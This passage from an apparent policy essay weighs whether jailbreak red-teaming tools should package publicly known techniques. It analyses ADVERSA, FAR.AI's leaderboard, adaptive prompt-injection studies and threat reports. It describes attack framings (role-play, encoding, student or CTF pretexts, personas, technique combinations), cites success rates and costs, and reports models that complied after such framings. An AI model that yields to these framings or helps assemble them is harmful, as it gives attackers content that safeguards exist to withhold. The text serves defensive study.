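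All the versions of the rule based on public sources would include a public attack that still works, without any special condition, although this is the kind of attack most useful to both criminals and defenders. Someone who picked the best of 37 jailbreaks for each request could get a nearly perfect score on all three models that Souly and colleagues tested, even though all 37 were public. Excluding every attack that still works would leave a tool full of attacks from which defenders can no longer learn much. So an attack's effectiveness can't be enough reason to exclude it, though it does make the other questions more important.

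**A new combination of two public techniques.** The shop's developer might translate a request and then encode it. Both steps are public, but perhaps nobody has described the combination. Twenty techniques can form 190 pairs, or 380 if the order matters, and the literature won't document them all. A maker who required a source for every pair would have to bar users from chaining techniques, but one who required no sources could release a powerful new attack and call it public.

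garak's standard for demonstration suggests a way to decide. If the combination unlocks something that neither technique unlocks alone, the maker can treat it as a new attack. If it does about as well as the better of the two, the existing sources are probably enough. This does mean testing the combination before release, and the result may change with the next model.

Toolmakers can't avoid putting public techniques into new wording, because their tools produce new wording. garak allows prompts that software generates during the run, and one of its role-play probes builds many prompts by combining different characters, actions and activities. Nobody could find an earlier source for each sentence, so a workable rule has to allow new wording when the technique is public. But Wang and colleagues' results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that a template can matter a great deal, so the new wording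 may be the most useful part of the release.

### ADVERSA

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had to deal with this last problem in *ADVERSA*. ADVERSA is an adaptive red-teaming framework in which one LLM writes attacks, a target model replies, and the exchange repeats for up to ten rounds. Three LLM judges score each reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable content), and the attacker never sees the scores.

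The experiment covered five harmful goals and three targets: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models also served as the judges, so in every conversation one judge scored its own replies. Four of the 15 conversations, or 26.7%, ended in a jailbreak. Three of the four succeeded on the attacker's first message, and all three judges gave them top marks. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused at first but complied after the attacker presented the request as a security-awareness exercise.

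The study used one conversation for each goal and target, which is too few to rank the models. It does show that known framings, such as presenting a request as academic research, still worked at least once on models from 2026.

Owiredu-Ashley made different decisions about different parts of the work:

- The paper names the general framings, because earlier papers had already documented them.
- It withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers without enough benefit to research. Researchers can ask for them.
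- It also withholds two of the five harmful goals, which verified safety researchers can request in summary.
- Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the companies whose models gave way, on the grounds that the framings were widely known and no new technical weakness was involved.
- The release includes the code, the scoring records and the model trained to write the attacks.

The first two decisions are consistent, since the paper publishes the technique because it is already public and withholds the wording because it is not.

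Not telling the companies is harder to defend. If the exact prompts add enough detail to be dangerous to publish, they probably also contain something that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could use. Sending them privately would have taken very little effort and given attackers nothing. The companies may well have known that academic framing could work in general, but not that these particular requests got full answers on the first try. That a technique is widely known suggests that publishing it does little harm, but the companies it targets may still have something to learn.

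Releasing the attacker model also makes withholding the prompts less effective, because anyone who runs the model can generate new ones. Owiredu-Ashley trained a special model because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. The release lets everyone else avoid those refusals too.

How much this helps attackers is uncertain. The experiment ran the model on four expensive data-centre chips, though people can rent these. Training took about ten hours on one chip and used public benchmarks and generated examples, so a skilled attacker could build something similar. The model is also unreliable. It refused three times to write an attack during the experiment, and in longer trial conversations it drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. The release probably helps less skilled attackers more than skilled ones.

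The early successes somewhat support the claim that simple attacks are easy to rediscover, since a program generated effective wording by itself. But the program was reusing public techniques, such as personas and appeals to authority, that were included in its training examples. The evidence would be stronger if it had produced those techniques without examples.

A rule that allows publicly documented techniques would allow ADVERSA's framings. It would also allow its withheld prompts, because new wording of a public technique normally passes. It is unclear whether the rule would allow the attacker model, which is a means of producing attacks rather than a technique. Owiredu-Ashley treated the prompts more strictly than the rule would, and the model that wrote them more permissively.

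### Making a technique public so that it qualifies

Anyone can make an attack eligible under this rule by publishing it. Suppose a tester discovers a new attack, describes it on her own blog and submits it to a tool the next day with a link to the post. The attack now qualifies, although perhaps only her friends have read about it. Most people will first hear of it when the tool is released, but the maintainers can truthfully say that it was already public.

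A toolmaker can also make a technique public by releasing its own research. Once SpecterOps releases a new technique through Jailbreaker, the technique is public and other makers can add it to their tools. With an open-source project, submitting a technique may be enough to make it public. For example, anyone can read a new probe proposed through garak's public repository before a maintainer decides whether to accept it.

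This also gives people a reason to publish early. A tester who reports an attack privately to the shop and waits for a fix has no public source to cite, while someone who posts it immediately has one and may get credit for adding the attack. Even a small credit can matter to a researcher building a reputation, and garak permanently names its contributors in the project credits.

Maintainers could refuse sources written by the contributor, but that would exclude many of the researchers who understand an attack best, and two contributors could still cite each other's work. ATT&CK's requirement that a technique has been used in real attacks is harder to meet with a blog post, but it makes defenders wait until someone has been attacked. A less rigid rule would accept the contributor's source as a record of the technique but ask for separate evidence that attackers already know it, such as independent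 reports or logs of attempted attacks. This would take more work than checking a link, but it would test the claim that justifies inclusion, that attackers learn little new from the tool.

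## Whether packaging a public technique helps attackers

Someone who has read that encoding gets past chatbots must still choose an encoding, find or write a program for it, send a few dozen messages and check the replies before the shop's assistant gives him the discount code. A red-teaming tool does all of this for him. It may teach him nothing about encoding, but it cuts an evening's work to ten minutes and lets people who could never have managed the attack by themselves carry it out.

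A red-teaming tool can provide marginal uplift, meaning it adds to people's ability to cause harm, by teaching them something new or by making what they already know easier to use. Including only publicly documented techniques limits how much the tool teaches. Because red-teaming tools exist largely to be convenient, they can still make those techniques easier to use.

### Who gains from convenience

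A ready-made converter lets an attacker use a technique without knowing how to program. If the tool also sends the messages and judges the replies, it saves time. A record of what has worked before reduces the number of attempts needed, which also saves money when each call to the target costs money. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with MemoAttack, such a record roughly halved the attempts per success.

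How much misuse packaging adds depends on who the attackers are. A customer who wants $10 off will probably give up after a few refusals, so he could succeed with a tool where he would otherwise have failed. A criminal group that employs programmers would have written its own converter anyway, and the tool saves it an afternoon. Packaging therefore probably adds mostly casual attackers, who tend to seek smaller gains.

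The worrying exception is a group with serious aims and few technical skills. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. A tool that applies the techniques automatically could replace some of that training.

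Uplift also depends on what attackers could use instead. If an AI coding assistant will write an encoding converter on request, including a converter in a red-teaming tool saves an attacker only a few minutes. Before such assistants existed, it would have saved a non-programmer much more time. The uplift from a piece of code therefore shrinks as the alternatives improve, and a decision to withhold it can become outdated.

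### A simple formula for misuse

A rough formula helps to separate the ways in which a release can help or hurt:

misuse = would-be attackers × share able to use the technique × success rate

The success rate here is the share of these people who eventually get what they want, which differs from the attack success rate in a test. If each message independently has a 9% chance of working, someone who sends ten messages has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once.

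Suppose that 1,000 people would like to misuse an assistant. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Share able | Success rate | Misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| After the release, weakness fixed | 8% | 20% | 16 |
| After the release, nothing fixed | 8% | 60% | 48 |

With the tool, 80 people can use the technique instead of 50. If the release leads to a fix that cuts the success rate to 20%, misuse falls by almost half despite the extra attackers. If nobody fixes anything, misuse rises by 60%.

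The release breaks even when the two effects cancel out. It reduces misuse only if

new success rate ÷ old success rate < old share able ÷ new share able

In the example, the right-hand side is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625, so the success rate has to fall from 60% to below 37.5%. If the tool had doubled the share of people able to use the technique, the success rate would have to fall below 30%. If it had multiplied the share by ten, the rate would have to fall below 6%, which few fixes are likely to achieve.

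A toolmaker doesn't know in advance whether a fix will follow. If the probability of a fix is p, the expected misuse after release is 48 − 32p, which is below 30 only when p is above about 56%.

Even that overstates the benefit of releasing the tool, because it assumes that nobody would have fixed the weakness otherwise. When the technique is public, the developer may already be working on a fix. A fix without the release would leave 1,000 × 5% × 20%, or 10 misuses, compared with 16 if the maker also releases the tool. If there was a 50% chance of a fix without the release, expected misuse without it is 20, and the release lowers that only if it raises the chance of a fix above 87.5%. If the chance was already 70%, the release can't reduce expected misuse even if it makes a fix certain.

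The better known a technique is, the less a tool that includes it teaches attackers, but the more likely it is that developers would have dealt with it anyway. This complicates the usual argument for including public techniques, because a toolmaker has to assume the technique is equally well known when estimating the harm and the benefit.

But developers who build on a model can fix things too. The company that trained the model may have known about encoding for years while the shop's developer had no idea that her own assistant was vulnerable. She could find out by running a test, then remove the discount code from the system prompt so that the model can't leak it. For widely known techniques, most of the benefit probably comes from thousands of small repairs like this one.

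The formula leaves out several things that could reverse the answer:

- **Delay.** Suppose the figures in the table are for a year, and the developer needs some time to produce the fix. Until then misuse runs at 4 a month, and afterwards at 1.33. The year's total stays below 30 only if the fix arrives within about five months.
- **Switching.** Attackers who fail with one technique may try another, and a tool usually has plenty to offer. After the fix, 64 of the 80 able people fail. If half of them switch to another technique in the tool and half of those succeed, that adds 16 misuses, for a total of 32. The fix has then achieved nothing compared with the 30 before the release, assuming that people without the tool knew only one technique. Switching can also make the release look worse than it is, since some of the newly able people would otherwise have misused the assistant in another way.
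- **Severity.** The formula counts a leaked discount code and help with a weapon as one misuse each. Forty-eight leaked codes are plainly better than 30 codes and one weapon.
- **Automation.** A tool that keeps trying may raise the success rate as well as the share of people able to use the technique. With a 9% chance per message, fifty independent attempts succeed 99% of the time. If nothing is fixed, misuse would then be about 79 instead of 48.

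### What attackers can build from a paper

A toolmaker who withholds the code for a public technique is trying to limit the share of people who can use it. This works only if the code is difficult to write. Fang and colleagues found that it often isn't, as their agents rebuilt 30 published attacks in about half an hour each.

The agents' versions succeeded about as often as the published attacks overall, but the results differed depending on whether the agents could consult the original code. The 22 attacks for which they could averaged 1.97 points above the published success rates. The eight they built from the paper alone averaged 4.45 points below, with a success rate of 85.6% instead of 90.0%. Six of those eight fell short, the worst by 11.8 points. An attacker would hardly notice most of these differences.

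However, the eight attacks may have been easier to rebuild than the rest. Researchers may not release code because the paper already contains everything needed to rebuild the attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much code helps. Fang and colleagues tested this more directly by rebuilding five attacks with and without the original code. The rebuilt attacks had an average success rate of 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the code, while the papers had reported 77.0%.

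The code added only 5.3 points to EquaCode, which is mostly a template, but 48.6 points to GTA, which holds a conversation with the target and adapts to its replies. Code probably helps more with complicated attacks because they depend on many small choices that papers often leave out, such as when to retry and what format to demand. The researchers chose the five attacks partly because they were recent or had shown large gains in the main experiment, so the average of about 20 points may overstate what code adds to a typical attack.

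Rebuilding an attack is also cheap and quick. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used 3.86 million tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) per attack. Of these, 3.24 million were cached, which usually makes them cheaper. Without that discount, each attack would cost about $19 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. 82% of the runs finished within an hour, and the longest took 96 minutes.

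An attacker starting from nothing would need longer, because the half-hour doesn't include writing the agents' instructions or building the shared library that supplied 82.5% of the code in an average attack. But Fang and colleagues have put their code online, so an attacker may be able to skip this work too.

The choice of AI models also mattered more for complicated attacks. When the researchers replaced one of their three commercial models with Kimi-K2.5, a simple attack built from its paper alone had a success rate of 78% to 84%, compared with 79.2% originally. For GTA, a more complicated attack, one of these replacements cut the success rate from 100% to 46%.

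One reading of these results is that withholding code now protects very little. If anyone with $19 and an hour can build the program, a tool that ships it might raise the share of people able to use the technique from 5% to 5.5%, say, rather than to 8%. In the invented example, the success rate would then have to fall only from 60% to about 54.5% for the release to break even, so the release would be much easier to justify.

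The other reading is that publishing a description of an attack has become riskier. A paper without code used to be useful mainly to people who could program and had a few days to implement the technique. Now an agent can do much of that work, so a full description helps attackers more than it used to, and perhaps more than the researchers intended.

Both readings are consistent with the results, but they apply to different decisions. A toolmaker who wants to add an attack from a published paper can't undo the publication, so the ease of rebuilding the attack is a reason to worry less about the code. If the attack is unpublished, the same ease is a reason to be careful with the description as well as the code. Neither reading holds completely for attacks like GTA, because withholding the code still roughly halved the success rate.

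A collection of attacks may help attackers more than any single program in it. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models. Against GPT-5.1, a late-2025 OpenAI model, the average success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never worked and the best one worked 94% of the time. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the average was lower, at 9.13%, and half of the attacks never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

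Someone who rebuilt a single attack from a random paper would probably get poor results against either model. With all 30 in one program, they can run every attack and keep the best, using the published grid of results to decide where to start. The developer of GPT-OSS-120B benefits too, since a low average would otherwise have hidden the one attack that worked so well. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system may "lower the barrier for misuse" and call for responsible release practices, but they don't say what these would be.

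### How real attackers use public jailbreaks

In January 2025, Google described how government-backed hackers and propagandists had used its Gemini models. According to a copy of the report on compliancehub.wiki (2025), Google saw no original or persistent prompt attacks. Attackers used basic measures or publicly available jailbreak prompts, and failed to get past Gemini's safety controls.

Computer Weekly reports only a "handful" of such cases. In one of them, a state-backed hacker pasted public prompts into Gemini and added simple programming requests. Gemini wrote code to convert data from one format to another, then refused to write the same code in a different programming language. Gemini might well have answered the harmless first request without a jailbreak, so it isn't clear that the public prompts achieved anything.

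This suggests that old finished prompts are of little use against a well-maintained commercial model. It is weaker evidence that old techniques are of little use, because a red-teaming tool can put them into new wording.

Later that year, attackers had more success with simpler methods. The November 2025 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a hacker linked to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into. When Gemini refused, he claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a game in which security students break into practice systems, and Gemini gave him useful information. He later used the same story for phishing and other attacks. An Iranian group similarly claimed to be students working on a final project or authors writing a paper.

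These stories belong to the same public family of techniques as the academic framings in ADVERSA. Anyone can claim to be a student without a tool, so the share of people able to use these techniques is already close to 100%, and packaging can hardly increase it. Including them in a tool mainly leads more developers to test for them. But they are hard to defend against. As the Google analysts point out, the same requests would be harmless if they came from a real participant, so a model that refused all of them would also fail real students.

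Google says it disabled the accounts involved and used both cases to strengthen its filters and the model. But the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still describes state-backed hackers who assign Gemini the role of a senior security expert and invent a research project to go with it. The report calls this persona-driven jailbreaking and uses it as an example of a simple form of prompt injection, but gives no success rate.

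Attackers also adopt packaged tools when they are available. The same edition describes a hacker, probably linked to China, who used Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Both tools let AI agents look for weaknesses in computer systems, as professional testers also do. Other attackers experimented with a plugin for Anthropic's Claude that puts lessons from more than 85,000 software vulnerabilities, collected by a Chinese website between 2010 and 2016, into a form the model can use. They tried it even though the newest vulnerability was a decade old.

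Skilled groups also value convenience. According to the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, APT41, a Chinese state-backed group, repeatedly gave Gemini the introductory pages of open-source tools and asked it to explain them and suggest uses. This weakens the argument that packaging helps only amateurs, though a group that can get an explanation from Gemini also depends less on the toolmaker's instructions.

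In the same edition, Google's analysts examine Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. It actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, connected through open-source software such as Hexstrike. Buyers could have obtained the same models and software themselves, but they paid someone else to combine them and get around the safeguards. This is strong evidence that some attackers will pay to have public parts assembled for them.

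Many attackers don't need a jailbreak. HONESTCUE, malware that Google discovered in September 2025, sends Gemini prompts requesting short programs that would look innocent on their own. One such program downloads a file and runs it, which ordinary software often does. Because attackers can split a harmful job into harmless requests, toolmakers can prevent only some misuse by withholding jailbreaks.

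Blocking accounts doesn't always stop people for long. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, underground markets sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account. Criminals also break into companies' servers and run their own models there, which lets them choose a model that doesn't refuse.

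None of this is enough to fill in the formula. The reports describe individual cases but don't include how many people tried a public technique or how many of them succeeded. They also omit attackers the company failed to catch, who may be the most successful. Companies also choose which cases to publish. *Anthropic's Detecting and countering misuse of AI (2026)*, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones the company found. Someone who pasted an old jailbreak from a forum and failed would be unlikely to appear.

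Google doesn't connect any of the attackers above to garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo. This is only weak evidence that attackers don't use these tools, because the company that runs the model mostly sees the messages it receives, and an encoded request looks much the same whether a person typed it or a tool generated it. Toolmakers could learn a little more by adding a recognisable mark to the tool's messages by default, but an attacker could remove it from open-source software.

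### Whether publicity leads to fixes

The evidence on fixes is also mixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Google, however, argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

One study found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. The developers of those two models could have learned about the techniques beforehand, but their defences still failed against the combinations. The other two models did better, which suggests that a stronger defence was possible. Publishing a technique therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will defend against it, so including it in a red-teaming tool could still help them do so.

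But a tool helps only if the developer acts on what it finds, and some developers don't seem to. Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A public test with an embarrassing score might have been harder to ignore, but it would also have given attackers the jailbreak while the developer was deciding whether to respond.

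Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to build better reporting systems, so they have a reason to emphasise the failures. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Even so, their examples make it hard to assume that a fix will follow a release, and in the invented example the release was worthwhile only if the chance of a fix was more than 56%.

### The comparison with software exploits

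Security researchers also publish tools for breaking into ordinary software, and they have argued about packaging for decades. Metasploit, for example, is a free collection of ready-to-run exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. Supporters argue that a working exploit convinces companies to install updates they would otherwise put off. Critics respond that criminals download the same exploits.

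Happe and Cito (2025) write in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* that security professionals commonly release tools for general techniques as open source, but often tell the software's maker about an exploit for a specific flaw before releasing it. One of these open-source tools is sqlmap, which looks for places where a website is open to SQL injection.

A similar distinction applies to jailbreak tools. A converter that encodes any request resembles sqlmap, because both test for a type of weakness and may find nothing. A finished prompt that still works on a current model is closer to an exploit. This suggests toolmakers can release converters for known techniques more freely than logs of successful prompts.

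The industry is more careful with command-and-control software, which lets an intruder direct computers he has already taken over. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial example, often check the background of potential buyers. But Happe and Cito list Mythic and Havoc as free, open-source alternatives. An attacker who fails the background check can download one of these, so the check provides much less protection than if Cobalt Strike were the only such product. Checking the users of a jailbreak tool would also provide much less protection while garak remained open to everyone.

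Happe and Cito lean towards openness. They cite the argument that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, since criminals can buy similar technology on black markets and law-abiding people can't. The trade in Xanthorox and stolen AI accounts gives this some support. But black markets charge money, cheat some customers and attract the police, so attackers who can buy a tool illegally may still be better off when it is free.

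Happe and Cito also reviewed 15 systems that use LLMs to attack computers, and found that the researchers had released code or other artifacts for ten. The most common justification, given for 60% of the systems, was helping defenders prepare. For 20%, the researchers argued that the system was not yet sophisticated enough for real-world use. They point out that such claims can conflict with the results. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in five out of ten simulated networks, then argued in its ethics statement that the system's limited abilities would limit the harm. Toolmakers face the same temptation to announce a tool as powerful and then call it harmless when they discuss misuse.

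Toolmakers can learn from all this what security researchers do and how they defend it, but not whether packaged exploits led to more attacks or faster updates. Happe and Cito knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source security testing tools, and the arguments they cite don't include counts of attacks before and after a release.

Such counts could mislead, because toolmakers and criminals both prefer flaws that are widespread and easy to exploit. Attacks on a flaw might therefore rise after a tool includes an exploit for it, even if the tool had no effect. A fair comparison would need similar flaws whose exploits nobody packaged, or flaws whose exploits were packaged at more or less random times. A study of jailbreak tools would have the same problem.

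Even good evidence about software exploits would apply only partly to AI attack techniques, because fixes work differently. A software maker can often remove a specific flaw completely, but customers then have to install the update. For example, Microsoft released an update in March 2017 that fixed the Windows flaw used by an exploit called EternalBlue. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit in April, and in May criminals used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to computers that had not been updated.

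A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can protect all its users at once, which should make packaging a jailbreak less dangerous than packaging an exploit. But the fix is rarely complete, and the invented research project jailbreak has kept working for a long time. Developers can't patch the copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded, whereas Windows users in 2017 could install the update.

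The company that runs a model can also watch attacks as they happen. The Iranian group that posed as students pasted in a script containing its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. Makers of ordinary software usually can't watch the people who exploit it. An attacker who uses a packaged jailbreak on a hosted model therefore risks being observed by the company, which he wouldn't with a model on his own computer, and the packaging doesn't reduce that risk.

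Finally, exploits usually take more skill to write than jailbreaks. Most people couldn't turn a description of a Windows flaw into a working exploit, but anyone can pretend to be a student to a chatbot. Packaging a simple jailbreak therefore helps attackers less than packaging a typical exploit. The difference is much smaller for an adaptive attack that loses half its success without the original code, and a toolmaker has more reason to treat that code as cautiously as security researchers treat exploits.

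## What tests of known techniques find and miss

Suppose the shop's developer adds a filter to her assistant and repeats her test with role-play, translation and encoding. All three techniques are publicly documented, as a cautious toolmaker would want. This time, none of her 300 attempts reveals the discount code. Whether she should now trust the assistant depends on the test's coverage, meaning the share of possible attacks it includes.

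She tested three of the dozens of techniques in circulation and no combinations, such as translating a request and then encoding it. Each attempt was a single message, so she didn't test longer conversations, in which an attacker can work up to the request gradually. Her attacks were also static, so they didn't cover an attacker who reads each refusal and tries something else.

### What 300 failures prove

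If n independent attempts all fail, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For the developer's 300 attempts, that limit is about 1%.

If attacks on the assistant succeeded 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failing in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If the success rate were higher, 300 straight failures would be even less likely.

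A rate just under 1% may still be too high. At that rate, a customer who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting the code.

The attempts also have to be independent. If the developer sent 15 prompts 20 times each, she tested only 15 prompts, and up to about 18% of similar prompts could still work. The 1% limit also applies only to the kind of attempt she made. If 30,000 role-play messages all failed, she could lower the limit to 0.01%, but she would learn nothing about whether instructions planted in a product review would work.

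### 67 known techniques against four models

The FAR.AI report *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), mentioned earlier, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. This is good evidence that a tool limited to known techniques can still find serious weaknesses.

The researchers assembled 67 accessible techniques from research papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of them, because developers tend to block widely circulated prompts while the underlying method keeps working. They included only static techniques, which ruled out adaptive methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Adaptive methods can work better against well-defended models but cost too much to run on this scale.

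Of the 67 techniques, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The other 44 support a core strategy: 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as encoding, and six fixed follow-up messages.

If any two techniques could go together in either order, there would be 67 × 66, or 4,422, ordered pairs, and 287,430 sequences of three. Most of the pairs make no sense, because an attack needs a core strategy. Matching each of the 23 core strategies with one of the other 44 techniques leaves 1,012 pairs, which a tool could test exhaustively. But an attack can use many additions at once. With one core strategy, any selection of additions, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up, the number of combinations is

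23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

Further limits on what can be combined reduce this to hundreds of millions by the researchers' count, so they tested a sample of 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 requests per domain, and then on all 72. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

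| Model (June and July 2026) | Plain requests answered at least once in ten tries, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defender could have discovered serious weaknesses in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without any secret attacks. Testing with plain requests alone would have missed almost all of Gemini's weaknesses, because Gemini answered only one of the 360.

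The expert combined the same techniques far more effectively than random selection did. About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. A tool with all the right techniques can therefore still find much less than it could if its user doesn't know which ones to combine. The expert's combinations and the random ones did best in the same domains, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

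A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that no attack works. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of techniques all fail, the rule of three puts the share that work below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Among 100 million combinations, up to about 300,000 could still be universal jailbreaks.

The automated judge also limits what the test can find. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 replies, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and would usually not count as universal.

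Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The judge may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the expert found ten such jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. The companies' systems also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model could answer.

The researchers did not check whether the replies were accurate. They cite recent work suggesting that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable, but they plan to assess this better in later versions.

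### What FAR.AI's dollar figures measure

FAR.AI also expresses robustness in dollars, using two measures that are easy to confuse.

The first is the cost of the random search per universal jailbreak found, which was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The whole search against Grok therefore cost about $3,700.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the second measure estimates what he would spend before confirming his first. It assumes that he tries combinations in random order and drops weak ones early. The estimates, excluding biology, are $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two models had no successful jailbreaks, so the researchers applied the rule of three, calculating as if there had been three. This gave a minimum of $14,200.

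FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) concludes that the cost varies more than a hundredfold, but it compares $58, an average from the first measure, with more than $14,000, a minimum from the second. On the second measure alone, the cost for the two strongest models is at least 69 times that for Grok 4.5 for cyber threats and at least 139 times for chemical threats, so the conclusion is roughly right.

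All these estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and searches at random. Someone who copies a working jailbreak from a forum spends almost nothing, regardless of the estimate on the leaderboard.

FAR.AI named the models but limited what attackers could learn from the report. It redacted details of the successful jailbreaks and, in a chart of how much individual techniques help, labeled the techniques with numbers instead of names. The companies received an unredacted version before publication, and governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request it.

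### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI's test can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because its attacks succeeded against neither model. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models. Studies of adaptive attackers show how much a static test can miss.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used programs that revised their attacks based on earlier results, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

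Only 2% of the static attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. On a smaller set of scenarios, the best automated method succeeded in 69%, while in each scenario at least one human contestant succeeded.

The attackers in these tests were very strong. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attacking programs plenty of computing power. When the programs attacked filters, they were also given the filter's score for how likely a message was to be malicious, which most real attackers won't have.

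In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with five models, using an attacker that needs fewer resources and sees only how often its injections succeed. A filter called PIGuard blocked every static attack on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. The stronger attacker used by Nasr and colleagues had reached a 71% success rate against the same filter, though in a different setup. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap on a small model, where adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that had done well in static tests.

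Some defences withstood adaptive attacks. In the GPT-4o-mini test by Ma and colleagues, Progent, which limits an AI agent to the actions the user's request calls for, kept the attack success rate close to the rate for static attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed against an adaptive attacker, but a program that checked replies before users saw them let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The shop could use such a filter to protect its discount code, provided the filter also caught disguised versions of the code.

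If a model resists one adaptive attacker, that is also weak evidence that it would resist a better one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes and their best attempts as they searched for prompt injections. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request.

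When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, they failed in all 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, with up to 150 attempts per scenario. The rule of three would put the success rate below about 3%. When the agents ran on Argon itself, they succeeded against the same target in 13 scenarios within the same limit, and in 34 when the limit rose to 320 attempts.

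The 34% probably overstates the risk to a finished product. The Google DeepMind researchers switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, and a model may be more willing to take a harmless action than to steal data. But less than 1% of attacks carried over from a public contest had succeeded against recent Gemini models, so a test that reused those attacks would have made the problem look nearly solved.

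Kurakin and colleagues also tested how much a library of previously successful strategies helped the attacking model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the library raised a weaker attacker's success rate from 9% to 27%, but it barely changed Argon's, which went from 65% to 66%. A strong enough model can apparently work out the strategies without the library. If a tool includes such a model, leaving techniques out of its library may do little to limit defenders or attackers.

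Toolmakers who worry about misuse often don't release adaptive attackers. According to Kurakin and colleagues, this makes it almost impossible to repeat earlier adaptive tests when a new model comes out. They found only one open-source attacker they could reproduce, and it succeeded in two of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model. "Almost impossible" is probably too strong, since Ma and colleagues have released AutoDojo. Still, a defender who relies on public tools may be testing with a much weaker attacker than she will eventually face.

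### Single messages and longer conversations

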